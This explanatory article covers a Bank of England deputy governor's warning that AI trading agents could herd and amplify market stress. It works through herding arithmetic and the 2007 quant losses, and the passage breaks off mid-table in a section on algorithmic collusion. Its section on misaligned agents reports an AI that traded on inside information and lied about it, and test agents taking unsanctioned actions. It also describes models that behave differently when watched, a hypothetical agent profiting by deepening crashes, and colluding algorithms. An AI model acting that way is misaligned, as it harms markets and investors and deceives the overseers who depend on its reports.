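# Sarah Breeden's warning about AI trading agents and market stability

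## What Breeden said, and how much AI agents trade today

Sarah Breeden is the deputy governor for financial stability at the Bank of England. In a speech the Bank published on 30 June 2026, she warned that AI agents could make market swings worse in a crisis if many of them reacted in the same way to the same event, and that existing rules might not be enough to govern them. An AI agent works towards a goal by taking a series of actions on its own. An AI trading agent chooses and carries out trades in several steps without a person approving each one. Few financial firms yet let such agents trade, so the warning is mostly about a future market, and the dispute over it is about how that market would behave.

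Breeden belongs to the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee that identifies and acts on risks to the whole UK financial system. The law that created the committee came into force on 1 April 2013, according to the Bank's *FPC Summary and Record July 2026* (2026). The governor of the Bank chairs it, and the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, is a member. The committee sets an extra layer of capital that banks build up in good times and can run down in a slump. It can also issue directions and recommendations to regulators, but Breeden's speech used none of these powers.

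The warning relies on a few market terms. Volatility is how far and how fast prices move. Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price much, and price impact is how far a given amount of buying or selling moves it. Suppose buyers offer to buy 1,000 shares at 100 pence, another 1,000 at 99 and another 1,000 at 98. A fund that sells 1,000 shares gets 100 pence for all of them. If three funds each sell 1,000 in the same second, they use up all three bids and the last shares sell for 98 pence. If nervous buyers have cut their bids to 500 shares at each one-pence step, the same 3,000 shares push the price down to 95. Each fund sells the same number of shares in every case, but the price impact grows when they sell together and grows again when liquidity falls.

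Herding means many traders buying or selling the same thing at the same time. They may copy one another, or they may react alike to a common signal without watching each other. Breeden's warning concerns the common signal. Amplification follows if the first fall in price causes more selling, which pushes the price down further. Both can happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) notes that shares in AI-related companies fell sharply after the US midterm elections in November 2026, and that some hedge funds deepened the fall by selling to reduce their borrowing. The committee saw a similar effect in South Korea, where exchange-traded funds that use borrowed money rebalance in the same direction as the market and can add to a fall in share prices.

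### The speech at Sintra

At the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, began with the pace of the technology. In 2019 the length of software task that the latest AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and by 2024 about every four. Early generative systems produced content on request, and from late 2024 developers trained them to reason through requests. Agents now chain actions together. Breeden expected the financial system to run more autonomously as a result, with agents paying on behalf of shoppers and merchants, devising and executing trading strategies, and finding weaknesses in computer systems. The timing was uncertain. It depended on how capable models became, whether computing capacity kept up, where firms adopted the technology and how investors paid for it. (The Bank for International Settlements,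 which republishes central bankers' speeches, dates Breeden's appearance to 29 June, the day before the Bank of England published the text.)

Breeden's "most proximate" concern was cyber attack, not trading. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had described a step change in agents' cyber abilities. The same tools help defenders find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. But repairs have to reach banks, their suppliers and the energy and telecoms networks quickly, because attackers can study a published repair and work out the flaw it fixes. Models that anyone can download might trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. Breeden's remedies included an arrangement for one institution to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine set up in 2022, and a requirement that key firms be able to rebuild their core systems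 from nothing.

Financial firms put cyber risk first too. When the Bank and the FCA surveyed firms later in the year, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of a large-scale AI-related cyber attack as high or severe, and 80% gave the same rating to the risk over the next one to three years, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

Breeden discussed agentic trading second, in six short paragraphs. She said that, for now, trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her central claim was that agents that react in much the same way to one event or instruction "could amplify volatility in stress". She said the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted away from their original goals or from the aims of public policy. She connected this drift to misalignment,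 in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

The claim depends on the agents responding alike and the market already being under strain. Breeden did not say how likely either condition was, estimate the extra volatility or name a particular market. The rest of her remarks mostly set out a research plan. She said supervisors now have to ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what models do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. The Bank was working with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on Project Logos, which used simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

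Breeden suggested that the same work could examine whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, and whether designers could write public policy aims into the agents' objectives. It could also examine whether markets need guardrails such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move by a set amount, or kill switches, which stop a trading system and cancel its open orders. These guardrails would limit or halt trading across a whole market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Breeden also wanted central banks to use agents themselves, for instance to combine many kinds of data into early warnings, and perhaps to test those agents on a simulated copy of the financial system.

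Breeden discussed payments last. So far, agents have mostly recommended purchases and left people to make them, but technology firms and payment companies are trying to automate the purchase itself, so that a customer could tell an agent to book a holiday. The open problems are how a customer consents to many transactions at once, who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistaken or fraudulent payment, and whether every company will build its own closed system.

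UK financial regulation largely sets duties and outcomes for firms regardless of the technology they use. Drawing on both trading and payments, Breeden said, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." She said that having a human in the loop to approve everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability "may be needed". She did not announce a rule, a consultation on trading or a timetable.

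### How the press reported it

Headlines used the most dramatic phrase from Breeden's speech. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) said in its summary that autonomous agents "risk causing 'market meltdown' and may need tighter regulation". The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) opened similarly. In the speech, Breeden used the phrase to describe a hypothetical event when she posed the question about guardrails.

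A second difference, in the cause of the meltdown, matters more than the tone. In the speech, the meltdown comes from *faulty* models, while the amplified volatility comes from agents that respond alike, even if none of them is faulty. Each agent could do exactly what its owner wanted, and the market could still fall further because they all sold together. The Next Web merged the two ideas and wrote that Breeden feared a meltdown from agents acting identically. They are different problems for a supervisor, because a firm can test its own model for faults, but testing that model alone cannot show whether other firms' agents will sell at the same moment.

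The Next Web also credited Breeden with the explanation that agents would respond alike because firms might deploy agents "trained in similar ways on similar data". The published speech gives no cause, though this one is a reasonable guess. The outlet correctly reported that Breeden had proposed no specific rules. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* stayed closer to the text throughout, quoting the lines on volatility and on the limits of human approval. According to press reports, Breeden also compared AI models to teenagers in the question-and-answer session, a remark that is not in the published text.

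Little of what Breeden said about trading at Sintra was new to people who followed the Bank, though her open doubt about whether existing rules would suffice was newer. In March the FPC had asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, the two uses she discussed at Sintra. On 1 April Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the House of Commons Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The letter described tests of how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

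### Trading algorithms and trading agents

Computers have traded for decades, and many firms already leave most of their trading decisions to automated processes. A common example is an algorithm that sells a large holding at close to the day's volume-weighted average price, which is the total value of the shares traded divided by their number. If 100 shares trade at £10 and 300 at £12, that price is (£1,000 + £3,600) ÷ 400, or £11.50. Suppose a fund manager decides to sell a million shares. The algorithm follows rules written by a programmer to split the order into small pieces and spread them over the day in proportion to expected trading volume, so that no single sale moves the price much.

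AI can be added to such a system without turning it into an agent. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private standards body for wholesale markets, uses this algorithm as an example of AI in a limited role. The AI forecasts prices and volumes, and ordinary code then splits, schedules and places the orders. In an order router, AI goes further and decides which exchange or other venue to send each order to. It makes this narrow decision at great speed and scale. The FMSB's most advanced case is a possible future system in which AI has replaced all the rule-based code and has broad discretion to invest, trade and check its own results, which would make it an AI trading agent in the full sense.

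AI agents differ from conventional algorithms in how their response to an event is determined, not in speed or automation. Conventional algorithms also place orders without a person approving each one. But an engineer can read a rule-based algorithm's code and work out what it will do if the price drops by 3%. Most current agents use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text. An LLM forms its response only when the event happens, so people have to observe the response to learn what it is. The FMSB concedes that with advanced AI it may not always be possible to trace an output back to particular inputs. It recommends that firms concentrate on monitoring model outputs and on setting independent limits around the models.

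An agent does not have to contain a language model. The FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two large dealers each use reinforcement learning, a method by which a system improves through trial and reward, to quote prices for corporate bonds. Each system adjusts its prices and order sizes with little human input. Both systems pull back from the market at the same moment and make a price jump worse. This is a small example of the mechanism Breeden described, but the FMSB has not observed systems with that much autonomy in the market.

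### How far agents trade now

Breeden cited the FMSB review when she said that firms mostly limit autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research. The FMSB groups uses of AI by how close they come to the market. Support tools write research reports, check trade documents or turn a client's chat message into a trade ticket, and they typically do not interact with the market. Input modules supply forecasts and measures of liquidity to larger trading systems, and are the use of AI in trading that practitioners mention most often. The last group makes decisions inside the trading system itself, as the order router does.

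In another of the FMSB's illustrative cases, a currency dealer uses a large language model (LLM) to read news, analysts' reports and central bank data and turn them into a signal about market mood. Other models combine that signal with prices and the dealer's own positions, and execution algorithms act on the result. Separate controls check the size and price of each order before it goes out. The dealer keeps the LLM several steps away from clients and exchanges because it is too slow for a more direct role.

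If anything, Breeden's summary overstated the agents' role. The FMSB says that no AI used in trading is fully autonomous and that, as far as it understands, firms do not use generative AI in direct trading at all. These observations call for some caution because the FMSB drew them from discussions with its own members, who run the systems, and it gives no count of firms or trades. The review also dates from February 2026, a long time ago in this field.

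The survey by the Bank and the FCA is more recent and includes figures. The regulators published it on 26 October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full set of questions, including those on agents. DIGIT gives the results for those 105 firms.

| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
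|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Firms could report more than one kind of agent, so the shares overlap. 80% had agents, and a further 14% planned to introduce them within a year. The most common kinds helped staff with office work or wrote code. Only the bottom row, which represents 2% of the 105 firms, or about two firms, comes close to what Breeden had in mind. The regulators also asked about sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for these, even counting plans for the coming year. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI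 trading despite 86% adoption*, reached the same conclusion about trading. The 86% in that title is the share of firms that use AI of any kind.

These figures are the best available on UK firms, but they don't measure the danger directly. The respondents include insurers and other companies that do little trading, so the share among active trading firms could be higher. The survey also counts firms rather than trades, so a small asset manager with autonomous agents counts as much as one of the market's largest dealers, whose agents would affect the market far more. It covers only regulated firms that chose to answer, and the Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence about those firms.

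JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report of 13 November, summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Nearly half of the capital-markets firms in a survey regularly used generative AI, according to Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026), published two weeks later.

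A Cambridge University research centre found that 52% of financial firms were already experimenting with agentic AI, Retail Banker International reported. This is consistent with the 2% in the UK survey, and isn't evidence of a sudden rush into automated trading, because the 52% includes experiments and covers every use of agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) also lists what firms use AI for in general. The leading uses are mostly internal, with process automation at 79% of firms and software engineering and data visualisation at 75% each. Customer support, at 74%, is the most common use that clients see. A bank whose only agent sorts invoices would count towards the 52%, even though that agent does no trading.

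The FPC set out how AI could threaten financial stability, including through trading in financial markets, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, told Parliament that AI did not yet pose a systemic risk. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee as a whole came to much the same view. It found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment, or in other central decisions such as whom to lend to or insure.

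According to the FPC, firms were holding back because they found advanced AI too hard to interpret and predict, and had concluded that the potential risks of using it for important decisions exceeded the potential gains. That calculation covers a firm's own profits and losses, but not the harm to everyone else if markets become more prone to sharp moves. The committee warned that firms' private incentives might not take such harm into account. Better models could therefore remove the firms' reason for holding back without reducing the danger to the market as a whole. The committee thought that such improvements could at some point accelerate adoption significantly.

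As of 19 November 2026, the FPC judged that the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions "continued to appear limited", although firms in general were adopting more agents. It called for safeguards to keep pace as firms gave agents more authority, and it restated Breeden's point that actions each firm intended could still add up to a destabilising result.

The Bank of England record of that meeting also covers agents that act for consumers rather than professional traders. Companies in other countries had recently launched such agents, and some banks had restricted their access to customers' accounts. The committee noted that even if all these agents worked as intended, they could respond in the same way to the same news or incentive and move deposits or investments faster. Firms and authorities would then have less time to react. A survey of how financial firms use their own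 agents would not cover consumers' agents.

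## The view that agents acting alike would deepen a market fall

Breeden's warning is based on the argument that agents using similar models, data and instructions reach similar decisions. When many of them sell at once, the price falls, which makes some holders sell more. The strength of the argument depends on how alike the agents' decisions are and how much new selling a fall in price causes.

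The FPC made this argument in the Bank of England's April 2025 paper on AI in the financial system, fourteen months before the Sintra speech. The committee thought firms using AI might take increasingly correlated positions because they relied on the same few open-source or vendor models, drew on the same data, or arrived at very similar designs. If they had also bought with borrowed money, a shock could force them to sell the same assets at once, and each firm's sales would lower the price for the others.

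The committee called the practical implications uncertain. It also cited interviews by the International Monetary Fund in which herding and market concentration was the most frequently named risk of generative AI in capital markets. The interviews show what practitioners worry about but aren't evidence that agents herd.

### How agents come to make the same trades

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes an AI trading agent as a loop with four parts. The agent takes in prices and news (perception), looks up what it has stored from earlier trades (memory), decides what to do (reasoning) and places orders (execution). Two funds can share a supplier for most of these parts. They may subscribe to the same news feed, rent the same LLM and adopt the same standard risk limits. Their agents probably differ most in memory, because each stores its own history.

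Suppose a central bank publishes a statement that may or may not signal higher interest rates. A hundred human fund managers would interpret it in different ways, and those who thought it harmless would buy from those who sold. If most of the managers use agents that run on the same LLM, and that LLM tends to interpret such statements as alarming, most of the agents sell and few buyers remain. The difference is smaller when the news is unambiguous, because human managers would also have agreed about it.

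Pedersen (2009), in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, explained why human traders can end up with similar positions without copying one another. In the textbook model of investing, everyone who independently analyses the same data ends up with the same portfolio, the one with the highest return for its risk. Real traders use different methods and are far more diverse, but Pedersen expected at least the most sophisticated to hold overlapping positions because they pursue the same goal. By this reasoning, AI agents could become more alike as they improve, even if rival companies build them.

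There are also good reasons to expect agents to act differently. According to the Bank of England, high-speed trading firms and hedge funds that trade by computer model mostly develop their models in-house, and their experiments had generally not found one technique that beats the others across a range of tasks. Funds also have different owners and obligations, so a pension fund that has to hold bonds for thirty years would give the same LLM different instructions from a hedge fund betting against bonds. The correlation between agents would therefore be well below 1, though it doesn't have to be close to 1 to deepen a market fall.

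### The arithmetic of similar orders

Imagine N traders who each place one order, with purchases counted as positive and sales as negative. On average the orders are zero. Their standard deviation, the typical size of an order in either direction, is σ. The correlation ρ measures how closely any two traders' orders move together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The variance of the total order, which is the square of its standard deviation, has one term of σ² for each trader and one term of ρσ² for each trader paired with each of the others:

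Variance of the total order = Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ² = Nσ²[1 + (N−1)ρ]

If the traders act independently, most of their buying and selling cancels out. A hundred traders with typical orders of £1 million typically produce an imbalance of £10 million. If their orders have a correlation of 0.3, the imbalance is about £55 million, and if they all do the same thing, it is £100 million.

| Correlation between any two of 100 traders | Standard deviation of the total order | Equivalent number of independent traders |
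|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10σ | 100 |
| 0.05 | 24σ | 17 |
| 0.1 | 33σ | 9 |
| 0.3 | 55σ | 3 |
| 1 | 100σ | 1 |

The last column is N divided by [1 + (N−1)ρ]. At a correlation of 0.3, the average order of the hundred traders varies as much as the average order of about three independent traders. Adding more traders at the same correlation adds very little diversity to the market. With 1,000 traders, the equivalent number is still about three, and it never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 3.3, however many join.

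The total order would vary less if the traders used LLMs from several suppliers. Suppose the hundred traders divide equally among five LLMs, with a correlation of 0.3 between traders on the same LLM and none between traders on different ones. The standard deviation of the total order falls from 55σ to 26σ. Assuming no correlation between traders on different LLMs is optimistic, because their agents would still read the same news.

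The formula treats all traders as equal in size and equally correlated, and it holds σ fixed. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, explain why the last assumption matters for investment portfolios, whose variance follows the same rule. The correlation between holdings can rise simply because each has become less volatile, and then the portfolio is no riskier. Similarly, if AI raised the correlation between traders from 0.1 to 0.3 but made their typical order 40% smaller, the imbalance would be about the same as before.

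Correlations measured in calm times can also understate how closely investors' returns move together in a crisis. Khandani and Lo compared the returns of 13 hedge-fund indexes from April 1994 to December 2000. The correlations were noticeably lower when they left out August 1998 alone, the month when Russia defaulted on its debt and many funds had to sell at once. AI agents could likewise trade differently for years and still sell together in a crisis.

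### How a fall in price causes more selling

So far the price has moved only once. Now suppose that every 1% fall causes sales that push the price down a further k%. A first fall of s leads to a second of ks, a third of k²s, and so on:

Total fall = s + ks + k²s + … = s/(1−k)

If the first fall is 2% and k is 0.5, the later falls are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total is 4%. If k is 0.8, the total is 10%. If k is 1, every round is as large as the one before, and the fall has no limit unless other buyers appear.

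The value of k depends on how much people sell when the price drops and how far those sales move the price. Borrowing affects how much they sell. Suppose a fund has £100 of its own money and £200 of debt, and holds £300 of shares, three times its own money. If the shares fall by 1%, they are worth £297 and the fund has £97 of its own money left. To get back to three times its own money, it can hold only £291 of shares, so it sells £6 worth, or about 2% of its holding. If such sales by all similar funds push the price down by another 0.5%, k is 0.5. If nervous buyers have halved the size of their bids, the same sales might push the price down by a full 1%, and k is 1. A fund with no debt wouldn't have to sell unless its own risk limits required it to cut its holdings after a loss.

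Lenders can also raise the margin, which is the money a trader has to put up to hold a position. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, give the example of October 1987, when the margin on one futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. A trader with $150,000 available could hold 30 contracts at the old margin but only 10 at the new one, so the trader might have had to sell 20, even without losing money on them. Lower prices caused larger margins, which caused more selling. Dealers who would normally have bought ran out of money too. By the end of 19 October 1987, 13 of the specialist firms that kept trading orderly on the New York Stock Exchange had no buying power left.

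Brunnermeier and Pedersen built a model of how these effects combine. In a loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' capital, which forces them to sell. In a margin spiral, falling prices lead lenders to ask for more margin, which also forces traders to sell. The total fall can be written as an infinite series like the one above, with one term for each trip around the loop. Together, the two spirals deepen a fall by more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if each spiral had a k of 0.3, either one alone would make a fall 43% larger, but the two together would make it 150% larger.

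In the model, k also isn't a fixed property of a market. While traders have spare capital, a small loss doesn't affect the price, but once losses pass a certain point, the price can drop suddenly. In one numerical example, a security worth 120 can trade at either 120 or about 94, depending on whether traders can finance enough purchases. After a large enough loss of capital, the higher price is no longer possible. This fits Breeden's condition that the market is already under stress. It also means that calm in a market with many AI agents would be weak evidence that the agents are safe.

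The 2022 crisis in UK government bonds, called gilts, gives an idea of how large k can get. After the government announced its "mini-budget", the interest rate on gilts rose by more than a percentage point in four days, and their prices fell. Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which often borrowed to buy gilts and had to sell them to reduce their debts when prices fell. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) compares gilts of similar maturity that these funds held in larger and smaller amounts. It finds that, at the peak, the forced sales had lowered prices by about 7%, roughly half of the total fall. If half of a fall comes from the selling that it set off, k is about 0.5.

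That figure is rough. Pinter and colleagues treat their estimate of the forced selling as a lower bound, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy gilts before the selling had finished. Liquidity also worsened as the funds sold. According to *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, trading costs rose sharply, and the gap between the prices that different traders got for gilts more than doubled within days.

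Similarity between agents can raise k as well as the size of the first fall. Suppose five funds have rules to cut their holdings when prices fall by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% respectively. A 4% fall makes two of them sell, and the other three could even buy. If all five take the same advice and set their limits at 4%, that fall makes all five sell.

### The quant losses of August 2007

The closest historical match to Breeden's scenario involves hedge funds that traded by computer model, whose managers are known as quants. The funds bought shares that their models rated highly and sold short an equal value of shares rated poorly, which means they borrowed those shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less. A general rise or fall in the market was supposed to leave the funds unaffected. By mid-2007 quants held $300–400 billion of such positions, according to estimates that Pedersen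 cites.

In the second week of August, many of them suddenly lost money at the same time. A fund at Renaissance Technologies, one of the most successful firms in the business, had fallen 8.7% since the start of the month. Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20%, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in a week. Yet the main share indexes rose on 7 and 8 August, when the heavy losses began.

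Hedge funds don't publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo used a simple strategy as a stand-in. Each day it bought the US shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. The strategy makes money when prices reverse and loses it when they keep moving in the same direction, as they do while someone is selling a large portfolio. Khandani and Lo calculated the returns twice, the second time with the amount of borrowing they thought realistic for such funds, which was $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for every $1 of the fund's own money.

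| Simulated daily return | 7 August | 8 August | 9 August | 10 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With little borrowing | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| With realistic borrowing | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |

The borrowing fund lost a little over a quarter of its money in three days and made most of it back on the fourth. For a manager who held on all week, the daily returns would have added up to a loss of 1.72%. Many couldn't hold on because they had reached their lenders' limits or their own, and they sold before the rebound.

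Khandani and Lo concluded that the trouble probably began when one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on unrelated mortgage investments. The sales moved the prices of shares that other quants also held. Those quants lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. Pedersen's minute-by-minute data fit this account. A typical quant portfolio lost money in 90% of the ten-minute intervals on 7 August, a pattern far too regular to be a response to news. Some lenders to the funds estimated that total positions shrank by about half.

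In a second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July. They also found that liquidity fell sharply in the second week of August. Traders who normally profit by buying from hurried sellers appeared to have withdrawn from the market starting on 8 August, when the sellers needed them.

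The funds had similar positions because they had learned from the same past prices and company accounts and found the same profitable patterns. Many also measured risk with software from the same few companies, such as MSCI Barra, Northfield and APT. Although the funds wrote their own trading programs and guarded them closely, they ended up with much the same bets. It is therefore less reassuring that trading firms build their AI models in-house.

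The strategy's popularity also led funds to borrow more. The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, before trading costs, but only 0.13% in 2007, after a great deal of money had gone into similar strategies. A fund would have needed more than four times as much borrowing power in 2007 to earn what it had earned in 1998. Khandani and Lo ran the same strategy through August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing, and found no sign of stress. They suggested that in 1998 less money was following such strategies and the funds were borrowing less. AI agents that compete for the same small profits could likewise lead their owners to borrow more.

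The episode is good evidence that similar portfolios can turn one fund's sale into losses for many, but weaker evidence for the rest of Breeden's worry. The models didn't all react to one piece of news, and Khandani and Lo don't think any particular algorithm failed. The damage was mostly confined to the quants and funds like them. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by nearly 3% on 9 August, a bad day but not a crash. The quants' portfolios recovered much of their losses within days. Khandani and Lo stress that their account is tentative, because they had no access to the funds' own records.

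### What AI adds to ordinary herding

One objection is that everything in this argument has already happened without AI agents. The FPC itself wrote that the risks of herding "are not new". If people and older programs already herd, AI agents might replace them without making market falls any deeper. AI would make falls worse only if it raised the correlation between traders, raised k, or brought more money under the control of traders who act alike.

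A faster fall isn't necessarily a deeper one, because the total s/(1−k) is the same whether each round of selling takes a day or a second. But speed matters because buyers need time to arrive. In 2007 the rebound came on the fourth day, possibly because new investors had noticed the low prices and had the money to buy. In 2022 the pension schemes had ample assets to rescue their LDI funds, but as Pinter and colleagues explain, moving the money could require trustees' approval, and the funds sold gilts in the meantime. If agents sell in minutes while potential buyers still have to call a meeting, the same amount of selling will move the price further.

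AI's advantage in speed is smaller than it sounds, though, because conventional algorithms already trade much faster than people, as the 2010 flash crash showed, and LLMs are slower than those algorithms. Agents would speed up the decision to sell a large holding, which fund managers still mostly make themselves. In 2007 that decision seems to have taken many of them a day or two. Agents could also speed up decisions to buy, which would help limit the fall.

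The number of traders who could use agents is a stronger reason for concern. Khandani and Lo noticed that by 2007 stock-screening software and automated trading had turned many traditional stock-pickers into quants, so that funds with different styles were making similar trades. An agent that can read company reports and place orders could do the same for small funds and private investors who could never have afforded a team of programmers. Going from 100 traders to 1,000 raises the standard deviation of their total order from 10 to 32 times that of a single trader's order if the orders are unrelated, but from 55 to 548 times if the correlation between them is 0.3. A larger market would have more buyers to absorb the orders, but not ten times as many if most of the new traders use the same agents.

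Shared suppliers are the most distinctive part of the case. The quant firms of 2007 shared data and risk software, but each worked out its own trades. Agents running on the same LLM would share that step too, so a flaw in the LLM or an update to it could change all their decisions on the same day. The Bank of England notes that financial firms depend on outside suppliers especially for the most powerful models, such as the latest LLMs, because these cost so much to build. It also notes that freely available models could make the market for models less concentrated. That would help only if firms chose different models rather than all downloading the same free one.

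Even so, two funds using the same LLM can give it different goals, data and limits, so they may trade differently. The FPC's paper doesn't estimate how correlated their trades would be, and researchers have only recently begun to measure this, in simulations with LLM traders.

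## The view that trading agents may pursue aims nobody gave them

Breeden also warned that agents' objectives could drift from the ones their owners set, or from the aims of public policy. Even if agents didn't act alike, one large agent could harm a market by itself if its training had taught it a harmful way to make money. According to a Hong Kong newspaper report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), Breeden compared AI models to teenagers because they lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching.

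The word "drift" suggests a slow change, which could happen in agents that keep learning while they trade. But an agent's goal can also be wrong from the start, without anyone noticing until market conditions change.

### How a trading agent can end up with the wrong goal

Owners can't write down everything they want from an agent, so they give it a measurable target. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, imagines an agent that must earn the highest return for its risk while staying within a value-at-risk limit. Value at risk is the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. It doesn't measure how large the losses are on those rare days.

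Suppose a trade earns £1,000 on most days but loses £1 million on one day in 200. Because the large loss comes less often than one day in a hundred, the value-at-risk figure shows no loss. On average, the trade loses about £4,000 a day. But a year of 250 trading days has a 29% chance of containing no large loss, and an agent that learned from such a year would rate the trade highly. It would have followed its instructions without deceiving anyone. AI researchers call this outer misalignment, a mismatch between the goal people specified and the one they had in mind.

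In inner misalignment, a system learns a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Brunnermeier's example is a system that learns to trade during decades of falling interest rates, when holding long-dated bonds kept paying off. The developers reward it for high returns, but the goal it learns is to hold long-dated bonds. Nobody can tell the two goals apart during training, because they lead to the same trades. When interest rates start to rise, the system keeps the bonds and loses money.

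Some AI systems have also broken explicit rules. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn told an AI system to obey securities law and maximise profits. It traded on inside information and then lied about it. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in a test of their cyber abilities had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and the task had nothing to do with trading. As Brunnermeier says of similar laboratory tests, such results show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

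### Hall's two imaginary traders

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, the FPC member who later told Parliament that AI did not yet pose a systemic risk, explained how such agents might affect a whole market. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes two imaginary AI trading agents, Val and Flo, in what Hall stressed was a thought experiment about the future. Each agent is a neural network, a system that learns from data and whose workings are hard to interpret.

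Val estimates what assets are worth, buys the underpriced ones and sells the overpriced ones. This helps everyone else by moving prices closer to fair value. If Val does it better than people can, investors move their money to Val and human traders leave the market. Hall had seen this happen in one part of finance. Early in his career, traders prepared several possible orders before the release of US employment figures and raced to send the right one. Nobody can now reasonably expect to beat machines at this.

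But a market that depends on Val could be brittle. As more money follows the same strategy, traders borrow more to keep up their returns, as quant funds did by 2007. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, whose risk calculations left out the violent markets of 1987 and which almost collapsed in 1998. Neural networks can also fail in ways that people don't. In 2014 researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network classified it as a gibbon with very high confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in prices could likewise turn a buy signal into a sell signal. A manager would struggle to tell whether the model had made an error or found something real in the prices.

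Hall also expected agents like Val to become more alike as firms settled on the best design, which would increase the risk of herding. He called this an intuition, and thought new AI models might at first make markets more diverse.

Flo analyses other traders instead of the economy. If Flo predicts that a pension fund will keep selling a bond, Flo sells too, even if the bond is already cheap. Some high-speed algorithms already do this over very short periods. Hall worried that Flo might learn that its largest profits come from unstable markets, and that it can make markets less stable.

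Suppose a share trades at 96 pence and several indebted funds have to sell if it reaches 95. Flo borrows shares and sells them at about 96, which pushes the price to 95. The funds' forced sales take it down to 90, where Flo buys the shares back and returns them, making about 6 pence a share. No one would see Flo behave this way on a quiet day, when no funds are close to having to sell. Unlike Val, which would do damage by failing at its job, Flo would do damage by making money, as its owner asked.

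Human traders can be tempted to do the same, and rules against market abuse exist to stop them. Hall didn't cite an experiment in which an agent had learned to make a crash worse, so this part of the argument relies on the incentive alone.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech at a workshop hosted by Deutsche Bank. The Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists it as "Principals and Agents". In economics, a principal is someone who gives a task to an agent whose interests may differ. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) applies the idea to financial supervision, where the supervisor, as principal, tries to make a bank, its agent, act in society's interest. A bank that uses an AI trading agent is also that agent's principal, so the supervisor is one step further from the trades.

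Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision. Hall had raised all three concerns in 2024. The first and third are connected, because the research he cited then had found that collusion reduced liquidity.

### How algorithms learn to collude

People usually have to talk to each other to fix prices. Hall drew on simulations by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in which trading algorithms achieved much the same result without an agreement or an instruction to cooperate.

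A small example shows why this could be profitable. Two speculators know that a share is worth 12 pence more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 1 penny, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 each (they compete) | 8p | £160 each |
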